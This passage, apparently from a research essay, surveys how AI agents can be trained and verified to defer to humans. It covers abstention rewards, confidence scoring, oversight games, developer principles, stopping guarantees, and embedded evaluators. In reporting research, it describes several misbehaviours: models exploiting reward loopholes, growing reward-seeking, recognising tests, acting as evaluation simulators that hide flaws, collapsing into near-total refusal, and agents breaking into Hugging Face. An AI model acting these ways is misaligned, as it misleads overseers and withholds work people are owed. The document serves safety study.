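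Che and colleagues reproduced this in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on a mix of easy and hard trivia. They tracked 500 questions the model could answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 100% to below 1% in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control, they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones.

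A 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps, but it recovered after more than 6,000, so the collapse need not be permanent. Mohamadi and colleagues saw a similar recovery sooner. With L = 10, their puzzle model abstained on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80 but on only 10% by step 300. Che and colleagues expect a collapse only when answering everything would lose points on average, and they built their training mixtures to meet that condition. The risk of collapse is a reason to check the mixture before training and to track how often the model answers questions it is known to get right.

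The training algorithm can also change the effective penalty. Many developers divide each attempt's advantage by the spread of rewards within its group. Suppose the agent abstains in 15 of 16 attempts at a ticket and answers wrongly in the other. The error's advantage is −3.9 whether L is 3 or 10, because a larger penalty also widens the spread. A single correct answer among 15 abstentions gets +3.9. When answers are this rare, every penalty has the same effect as L = 1, and the threshold moves to 50% whatever penalty the company chose.

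### Training confidence and applying the threshold later

Che and colleagues' repair takes abstention out of training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c. With Y = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error, its reward is

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2$$

The squared term encourages honest reporting, since the expected reward is highest when c equals the true probability of being right. On its own, it would also reward deliberate wrong answers. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports c = 0.3 gets 0.79 on average from that term, but it would get 1 if it always answered wrongly and reported 0. Weighting correctness by α = 2 raises the honest model's average to 1.39, while the always-wrong strategy still gets 1. Any α above 1 removes the incentive to answer wrongly.

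After training, the company withholds every answer whose confidence is below L/(1 + L), and it can change L without retraining. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this training raised the share of answers above the threshold from 47% to about 80% and improved accuracy and calibration. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state with a small added predictor, so they have not shown that a model would state it as reliably in words. They tested only short factual questions and one family of models.

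Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, go further and leave confidence out of the model's training as well. They train a model only to answer correctly, then fit a separate estimator to withhold doubtful answers. They compare this with three ways of training abstention directly, with each method answering the same share of questions. If the shares differed, a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right would look safer than one that answers 80% and gets 90% right, even though the second might be as accurate if it also answered only 5%.

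When all the methods answered the same share of questions, their method's error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than that of the best competitor, TruthRL, and 8 to 9 points lower than those of the other two. It beat TruthRL on only one of three models and was slightly worse on the other two. TruthRL seemed to improve on the original model by learning to answer better, not by abstaining better. The original model would have got about 84% of the questions TruthRL declined wrong, and a good confidence estimate applied to the original model did equally well. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5 also moved the share of questions it answered by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings, so adjusting the reward was a poor way to control how often it abstained.

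Training for accuracy often weakened the model's own signals of uncertainty, and the estimator worked well because the researchers refitted it after that training. The tests again used factual questions.

### Fixed and adaptive rewards

A fixed reward for abstaining can teach an agent to refuse almost every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained agents that search Wikipedia over several steps before answering. A correct answer earned 1 and an error 0, so with a fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining, an agent should answer whenever it has more than a 5% chance of being right. But the agent trained without any worked examples of searching refused 99.9% of questions, because refusing takes one step and always earns the reward, while searching earns nothing until the agent has learned to do it well.

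Their adaptive reward depends on the question. The researchers first measure how often an ordinarily trained agent answers it correctly, and call that share p. Abstaining then earns

$$1 - p^{\gamma}$$

where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, answering pays above p = 50%. With γ = 0.2, it pays above roughly 25%. The reward for abstaining also falls when the agent abstains more often than these estimates predict, and rises when it abstains less often.

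For agents that had first learned from worked examples, the results were as follows.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Abstained | Correct among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Adaptive, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

The adaptive reward kept more correct answers than the fixed one, made the answers slightly more reliable, and prevented the collapse in agents trained without examples. At more cautious settings, the two rewards gave similar results. Because γ reflects how much encouragement an agent needs to keep searching, not how harmful an error would be, a company would still have to test different values to find the one that suits its costs.

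### Learning when to ask and when to watch

The methods so far train an agent on the assumption that someone will handle whatever it defers. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, also model the human's decision about how closely to watch. At each step, a pretrained agent proposes an action, and a layer on top of it chooses to "play", which carries out the action, or to "ask". At the same time, the human chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The human can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. If the agent plays, the action goes ahead even if the human chose to oversee.

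Overman and Bayati prove that, under two conditions, a switch from asking to playing that benefits the agent cannot harm the human. The first condition is that the game has a potential, a single quantity Φ that changes by exactly as much as either side's own value whenever that side changes its policy. Each side's value V is then Φ plus a term that depends only on what the other side does:

$$V_{\text{agent}} = \Phi + U_{\text{agent}}(\text{human's policy}), \qquad V_{\text{human}} = \Phi + U_{\text{human}}(\text{agent's policy})$$

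If the agent gains by playing while the human's policy stays the same, Φ must have risen, so the human gains too unless U_human has fallen. The second condition, the "ask-burden" assumption, rules that out by requiring that U_human never falls when the agent asks less. The assumption could fail in the support company if a colleague relied on the agent's questions to notice that a product had changed, and Φ didn't include this benefit.

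Giving both sides the same reward satisfies both conditions, but it makes the guarantee nearly automatic, because anything that raises one side's reward also raises the other's. If private interests make each side's reward differ from a shared reward by up to κ per step, the human can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ here is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that limit is 40 points, compared with the 50 points lost for an unsafe action in the researchers' grid-world experiment.

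In that experiment, a robot that had learned its route before there was any lava had to cross a map where lava blocked the way. The simulated human knew only how to avoid immediate danger and picked at random among the safe moves. Asking and overseeing each carried a penalty of 0.1 points. Both sides learned to intervene on about 28% of steps, and the robot reached its goal without touching lava.

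The researchers also tested assistants on tasks with gaps in the instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock without a definite guest list. After training, the assistant asked the human at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. A second language model played the human, so the result does not show how a busy person would respond.

Such a game has another stable outcome, in which the agent never asks and the human never oversees, because neither benefits from starting unless the other does too. Overman and Bayati prove that a safe and stable arrangement exists whenever safety is possible, but not that training will find it. Their reward also relied on labels for unsafe actions, and a company that could label every unsafe action in advance would have much less need for an agent that asks.

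### A reward for deferring is still a training reward

All of these methods need a way to decide whether an answer was right or an action was safe. The experiments used answer keys and labels, but the support company relies on its judge, which approves 97% of billing replies when only 60% of the problems are solved. With L = 3, sending a reply earns 0.97 − 0.03 × 3 = 0.88 by the judge's verdicts, so training teaches the agent to send it. By real outcomes, the same reply is worth 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60, so the agent should have deferred.

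Raising the penalty is a poor remedy, because L would have to exceed 32 before abstaining looked better than answering on these tickets. The agent would then also hand over every other ticket it was less than 97% sure of. The adaptive reward also discourages deferral on the tickets where the training reward has failed, because p would come from the judge too. With p = 0.97 and γ = 0.2, abstaining earns less than 0.01.

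The company can avoid this trap by using the seven-day checks, not the judge, to decide which replies count as correct when it trains deferral. A separate confidence estimator makes this easier, because the company can refit it on a few thousand audited tickets without changing the agent. But the seven-day result is also a proxy, and an agent rewarded for it could learn to defer only where audits have found failures before, or to hand over any ticket likely to lower its score.

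*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* gives general reason to expect that models will learn to exploit a deferral reward too. The paper describes four games with built-in loopholes, including one in which models evaluate themselves, and models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. A deferral reward can still help if it fails in different cases from the task reward. Its errors are also easier to notice when it makes an agent ask too much, because colleagues will complain about needless questions but won't see the ones the agent should have asked.

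### What varied training favors

Training an agent to defer in many different settings, so that deferring becomes a general habit, might also encourage it to seek reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, and seeking reward is one of them.

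Varied training can reinforce reward-seeking more often than habits that help with only one kind of task. Suppose, as a simplification, that training consists of 1,000 updates spread over 100 kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind, such as checking whether a refund has cleared, gets reinforced about ten times. Working out what the grader wants and supplying it could help with every kind, so it could be reinforced up to 1,000 times. *Physics of RL* similarly finds, in a toy model, that reward-seeking can be very rare at the start and still dominate by the end if training is varied enough.

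"Ask when unsure" also works across environments, so training on varied environments could favor it too. Which of the two strategies becomes more common would depend on how common each is at the start and how much reward each earns.

Evidence is mixed on whether ordinary training produces reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking grew during one training run of OpenAI's o3. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 but did not find the increase. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training.

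Rewarding good character directly has also had uneven results. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to replicate an OpenAI study that rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). In one open model, the training improved these traits in new areas and made them harder to undo with hostile prompts. Other models improved much less, which Samyani and Jozdien attribute to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve.

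### Written principles

A reward covers only the cases someone scores, so developers also write guidance for models on cases that no score or instruction resolves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each published such guidance, and their documents differ on what a model should do when its task may be mistaken.

OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Within firm limits and under human oversight, a model should serve what people value, and instructions are usually the clearest signal of that. This resembles inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted. If a support agent's instructions reward closing tickets, the agent should infer that the company wants problems solved. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that more capable models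 need judgment where instructions don't cover a situation. However, an agent with a wrong idea of the company's intent could follow that idea faithfully.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, acknowledges that training is imperfect and that a model could have bad values without knowing it. It therefore asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight, even when its own ethical reasoning seems to favor undermining it. Claude may object or decline to take part, but should not deceive its overseers, sabotage a task or resist being shut down. In ordinary work, if Claude can't find a proper solution, it should say so rather than write code that merely forces tests to pass. This is close to Nayebi's proposal to rank deference above the task, but Nayebi uses a strict mathematical ordering, while the constitution asks for an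 overall judgment in which safety usually prevails.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct sets the strictest limits on how a model may finish a task. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, in THE Journal (2026), it ranks human control above capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. If a refund tool rejects a payment, the agent must therefore not work around the rejection, and it doesn't need to estimate what the company would want. The code helps less when an instruction is wrong but following it breaks no rule. Microsoft had not yet used the September draft in training, and planned a revision to guide development from 2027.

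A document changes a model only through training. If developers have a grader score how well each reply follows the principles, the grader's verdict is one more training reward. They can also train the model, without any score, on the text itself or on other documents about how the model behaves. Hu, Wright and colleagues report preliminary evidence in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that documents discussing Claude's tendency to exploit rewards, without showing examples, can make a model exploit rewards more or less often. Developers who train on such text therefore need to check what it implies about the model's habits as well as what it tells the model to do.

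## How could anyone verify that an agent will defer?

Whether a company trains deferral through rewards or written principles, it still has to find out what the agent learned. The agent should defer when its training reward has failed and seldom otherwise, even in situations that no tester foresaw. Tests can measure its behavior only in situations that someone thought of, so for the others the company needs either a proof or a way to notice failures as they happen.

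### Missed and needless deferrals

A missed deferral is a case the agent handles alone and gets wrong when the human it could have asked would have got it right. A needless deferral is a case the agent hands over but would have got right itself. An agent can avoid all missed deferrals by handing over every case, or all needless ones by handing over none, so neither count is very informative on its own.

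The company can find cases where the agent should have deferred by auditing the outcomes of tickets it closed alone. Needless deferrals are harder to count because the customer never receives the agent's own reply. For these, the company can ask the agent what it would have sent and have an expert judge that reply. Where mistakes are easy to reverse, the company could also turn down a small random sample of the agent's requests for help, let the agent answer, and check the result after seven days.

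Suppose the support agent receives 1,000 tickets, and 20 of them come from business accounts, which it never learned to recognize. Its colleague would solve every ticket.

| | Private accounts | Business accounts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Agent would get wrong | 98 | 15 | 113 |
| Handed over | 130 | 0 | 130 |
| Needless deferrals | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| Missed deferrals | 10 | 15 | 25 |
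| Error rate on tickets handled alone | 1.2% | 75% | 2.9% |

By handing over 13% of its tickets, the agent cuts its error rate from 11.3% to 2.9%. Handing over 130 tickets at random would have caught only about 15 of the 113 failures. However, the agent caught none of the 15 failures on business accounts. If a mistake costs $500 on those accounts and $20 elsewhere, these 15 errors cost $7,500, while the other ten remaining errors cost $200.

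A single threshold gives only one such result. To compare agents, the company can rank the tickets by each agent's confidence and plot its error rate against the share of tickets it handles alone. If the confidence measure is useful, the error rate falls as the agent keeps only the tickets it is surer of, but if the measure is useless, the error rate stays at 11.3%.

The confident end of the curve deserves the closest look. If all 20 business tickets are among the 100 the agent is surest of, at least 15 of those 100 are wrong. In that case, the error rate falls to 2.9% as the agent becomes more selective, then climbs back to 15% or more. An average over the whole curve would largely hide this rise.

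### Tests with planted failures

Testers can create failures instead of waiting for rare ones. They could train a copy of the support agent against a judge altered to approve private contract terms for business customers. They would know which tickets the altered judge gets wrong, and therefore when the agent should defer. ImpossibleBench similarly uses faulty software tests, and the CoinRun experiments move the coin.

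Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted trait a model organism. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), a marker labels each instance separately because the trait varies from prompt to prompt. Tests of deferral also need a label for each case, since a reward that fails on business accounts may still be accurate for all other accounts.

Tests also need matched pairs of tickets. If every planted failure looks strange, an agent can pass by handing over anything strange. So each ticket the judge gets wrong should have a twin that looks just as unusual but that the judge gets right. The agent should hand over the first and answer the second.

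Failures may be much more common in such a test than in deployment, so a larger share of the agent's deferrals may be justified in the test. Suppose an agent defers on 90% of the planted failures and 5% of the sound tickets. If half of the test tickets are failures, nearly all of its deferrals are justified. At the same rates in deployment, with failures on 20 of 1,000 tickets, it would defer on 18 failures and 49 sound tickets, so almost three quarters of its deferrals would be needless.

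If the agent defers on all of 60 randomly drawn planted failures, the testers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of failures of that kind, but they learn nothing about kinds they didn't plant. They could, for example, train deferral on seven kinds of failure and test it on three others. Success would be evidence that the habit transfers, but people also devised those three kinds, which may resemble the other seven in ways that real failures don't. An agent that defers to please its graders would also pass. Recent models increasingly recognize tests, and Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that this undermines evaluation results if models behave differently in deployment.

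### A guarantee for agents that can stop

A proof could cover situations that no tester tried, as long as they satisfy its assumptions. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies an agent that imitates an expert and may stop at any step. In the training environment, the agent sees each situation and what the expert did there. From a new environment, it has records of the situations the expert encountered but not the expert's actions. For example, a self-driving company might have complete data from its own cars but only dashcam footage from a new city.

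The new environment may respond to actions completely differently from the training environment. The guarantee has two parts. **Completeness** means that the agent rarely stops in the training environment. **Soundness** means that in the new environment, the agent does almost as well as the expert until it stops. Both parts are needed because an agent could be sound by always stopping, which would make it useless, or complete by never stopping, which would make it unsafe.

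Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, starts with a set of candidate policies and keeps those that reproduce every training demonstration. It runs one of them and uses a few others as validators. The agent continues while all validators would take the same action and stops at the first disagreement. Suppose every customer in the demonstrations had a private account. A policy that applies private terms to everybody fits the data, and so does one that looks up the account type. If the agent runs either one with the other as a validator, it stops when a business customer writes, because the two policies disagree.

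With too few validators the agent might stop too late, and with too many it would stop all the time. Goel and colleagues show that a small number is enough. Draw K validators and one rival policy at random from the same distribution. On any recorded run, each of these K + 1 policies has a point where it first disagrees with the running policy. Since nothing distinguishes the rival from the validators, the chance that it disagrees before all of them is at most

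$$\frac{1}{K+1}$$

With 19 validators, that is 5%. A standard theorem about two-player games then implies that a single way of drawing validators works against every rival, including the expert, whose policy the agent doesn't know. The number of validators doesn't depend on the length of the task or the number of candidates.

With n runs from each environment and N candidate policies, the bounds on the stopping rate and on the shortfall both shrink roughly in proportion to

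$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

Halving them therefore takes about four times as much data. A simpler method that tests each step separately would multiply the data needed by the square of the number of steps, which is 400 for a 20-step task.

The theorem still requires a lot of data. With a million candidates and about 155,000 runs from each environment, one setting of the theorem limits, with 95% confidence, stopping in the training environment to 5% of runs and the shortfall in the new environment to 17.5% of the greatest possible loss. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has far more than a million possible settings. Counting each as a candidate raises ln N, the natural log of the number of candidates, from 14 to about 11 billion, and the company would need roughly 800 million times as many runs. For policies that choose their actions partly by chance, as language models usually do,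 halving the error takes at least about eight times as many demonstrations.

The basic theorem avoids the shared errors that defeat a panel of judges by assuming that the expert's policy is among the candidates. At least one candidate is therefore right, and the validators nearly always stop the agent before it departs from that candidate. If no candidate can recognize a business account, the validators will all agree on the wrong terms and the agent will carry on. Goel and colleagues extend the result to this case, but the guarantee weakens the more often the best candidate departs from the expert.

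The agent also needs records of the expert at work in the new environment. The agent's human colleagues would have to handle tickets about a new product for a while before the company launched the agent on it. The theorem therefore covers changes that somebody has already encountered, even if nobody has labeled them. The theorem also doesn't generally limit how often the agent stops after the change, so a sound agent might hand over every ticket about the new product.

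Soundness by itself also doesn't cover what happens after the agent stops. An agent could make a mistake and hand the task to a colleague before the damage appeared. Goel and colleagues therefore prove another version, in which the expert takes over and losses count until the end of the task. This is closer to what the support company needs, because it limits the harm from an agent leaving the task in a state from which the expert cannot recover.

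Like Plaut and colleagues' agent, this one is safe from a misleading reward but can't reliably do better than the person it learns from. The basic theorem also assumes the expert follows the same policy in both environments. If the company decides that humans should settle all billing disputes, the old demonstrations no longer represent its wishes. An extension allows the expert's policy to change, but the guarantee again weakens as the change grows.

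### Turning a judge's scores into an alarm

A company that already has an agent and a verifier, a model that scores the agent's work after each step, may prefer a guarantee that works without changing either. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) provides one if the company has a calibration set of past runs, with the verifier's scores and a label for whether each run succeeded.

E-valuator asks how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one. Let g be the estimated probability of success given those scores and π the share of all runs that succeed. The ratio after step t is

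$$M_t = \frac{1-g}{g}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Suppose 80% of runs succeed. If the scores lower the estimated chance of success to 50%, the ratio is 1 × 4 = 4. If they lower it to 20%, the ratio is 4 × 4 = 16. If the probabilities are exact, at most 10% of successful runs would ever reach a ratio of 10, by the same inequality that limits false alarms in the betting test. The agent can therefore check the ratio after every step without exceeding that 10% limit.

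In practice, the method has to estimate the probabilities, so Sadhuka and colleagues set the threshold from data. They record the highest ratio each successful calibration run reached and choose a threshold that few such runs exceed. To keep false alarms below 10% with their settings, the company needs at least 49 successful runs. With fewer, the method never raises an alarm. In their experiments, a few hundred calibration runs gave good results.

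They tested the method on six sets of mathematics problems and factual questions. The table shows results at a permitted false-alarm rate of 40% on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts to answer.

| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score | 60% | 84% |
| Verifier score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

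The raw score caught slightly more failures than E-valuator but broke the limit. E-valuator stayed within the limit and caught more than twice as many failures as the calibrated threshold on the raw score. Even so, if 800 of 1,000 support tickets were going to succeed, an agent with these rates would defer needlessly on 248 of them and fail to defer on 44 of the 200 that would fail.

The guarantee limits only needless deferrals, so an agent that never deferred would satisfy it. Overseers of an agent with a failed reward worry more about missed deferrals. Sadhuka and colleagues note that a user can swap the two hypotheses to limit those instead. The company would then calibrate on failing runs and hand over every ticket that the test had not cleared. To limit missed deferrals on business accounts to 10%, it would need at least 49 failed business tickets, which means about 3,300 tickets at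 the rate in the first table.

If the verifier's scores look the same whether a run succeeds or fails, no threshold can do better than guessing. The company could then keep missed deferrals below 10% only by handing over about 90% of all runs. The labels also have to come from outcome checks, as they do when the company trains deferral. The guarantee holds only for new runs that resemble the calibration set, so it may no longer hold when a new product arrives.

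### Would the agent tell the truth about a failure?

An agent may know that its reply won't solve the customer's problem, even if no verifier can tell. The company could train it to answer "Will this reply work?" and to defer whenever its answer is no. Researchers call the general task of getting a model to report knowledge hidden from the people asking **eliciting latent knowledge**.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) proves that correct feedback cannot by itself guarantee honest answers. It compares an honest agent, which reports what it believes, with an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answer its evaluator would consider true. In one example, an agent learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. If the engineer labels all the training code correctly, both agents give the same answers and earn the same rewards.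 When later code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find, the honest agent reports the flaw, but the simulator calls the code correct.

As in the argument about judges that share an error, two different explanations fit all the available data. By the theorem, if the evaluator never errs in training but would err in some other situation, a training method that doesn't favor one equally capable agent over another may produce the simulator. More labels of the same kind don't help, because both agents get all of them right.

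Imperfect labels make the problem worse if the evaluator's mistakes follow a pattern the agent can learn, because predicting those mistakes then earns more reward than answering truthfully. Suppose reviewers misread the contract in 3% of the training tickets. An honest agent that answers every ticket correctly scores 97%, while a simulator, which predicts the reviewers' answers, scores 100%. Friedl and colleagues prove that every agent that maximizes such a reward is a simulator.

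The same ambiguity affects deferral. An agent trained on perfectly labeled planted failures could learn to defer whenever its reward has failed, or only when its testers would recognize the failure. These rules agree on every planted failure, because the testers know about all of them, but diverge in situations that no tester foresaw.

The theorem shows that training can go wrong in this way, but not how often. It concerns ideal agents that act optimally under every change in their environment. Real training algorithms also find some solutions more easily than others, though either solution could be the easier one. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback based on a model's internal workings, which might distinguish agents that behave the same way.

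Overseers can also make some hidden facts visible. The support company can wait seven days to see whether the problem comes back, then check the agent's answer against that outcome instead of a reviewer's opinion. This narrows the range of questions on which honesty and simulation differ, but it leaves the questions whose answers nobody ever learns.

### Checks after release

Since tests and proofs leave such gaps, the company has to keep auditing random tickets after release and counting missed deferrals, with a separate count for business accounts. If it picks the tickets after the agent has finished them, the agent can't take special care with just those. Earlier results become weaker evidence when the company releases a new version of the agent or a new product.

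The company that deploys an agent usually can't see how the developer trained it, but outside evaluators who work inside the developer can. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets outsiders examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

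This goes further than the earlier arrangement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from when they assessed the company's claims about misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have blocked publication but did not, and it made no redactions.

Giving outside evaluators more access doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to disclose this, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

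OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying, among other things, whether training gives models an incentive to subvert oversight.

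Transluce will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which bears on whether anyone should trust a good test result. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides on requests for more access, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also calls the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman promised.

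Evaluators inside a developer could answer questions about deferral that a customer can't. They could check whether the training reward gave any credit for asking, and whether supposedly new test cases had already appeared in training. They could also compare versions from different stages of training, which Højmark and colleagues had to do to see that o3 sided more with the grader over time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version come too late for some failures. Its example is an incident much earlier in development, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

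Giving outside evaluators access does not remove the ambiguity that Friedl and colleagues describe, because a model could also learn to predict the opinions of outsiders who judge only its behavior. Evidence about the model's internal workings might help. That makes Goodfire's part of the program interesting, although its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

A small team also can't repeat a four-month study for every update. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The support company could rerun a fixed set of planted failures on each new version of its agent, and the evaluators could keep another set that neither the company nor the developer has seen. OpenAI's first assessments concern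 models in training and internal use, so even after a favorable report, the support company would still have to check whether its business customers got the right contract.
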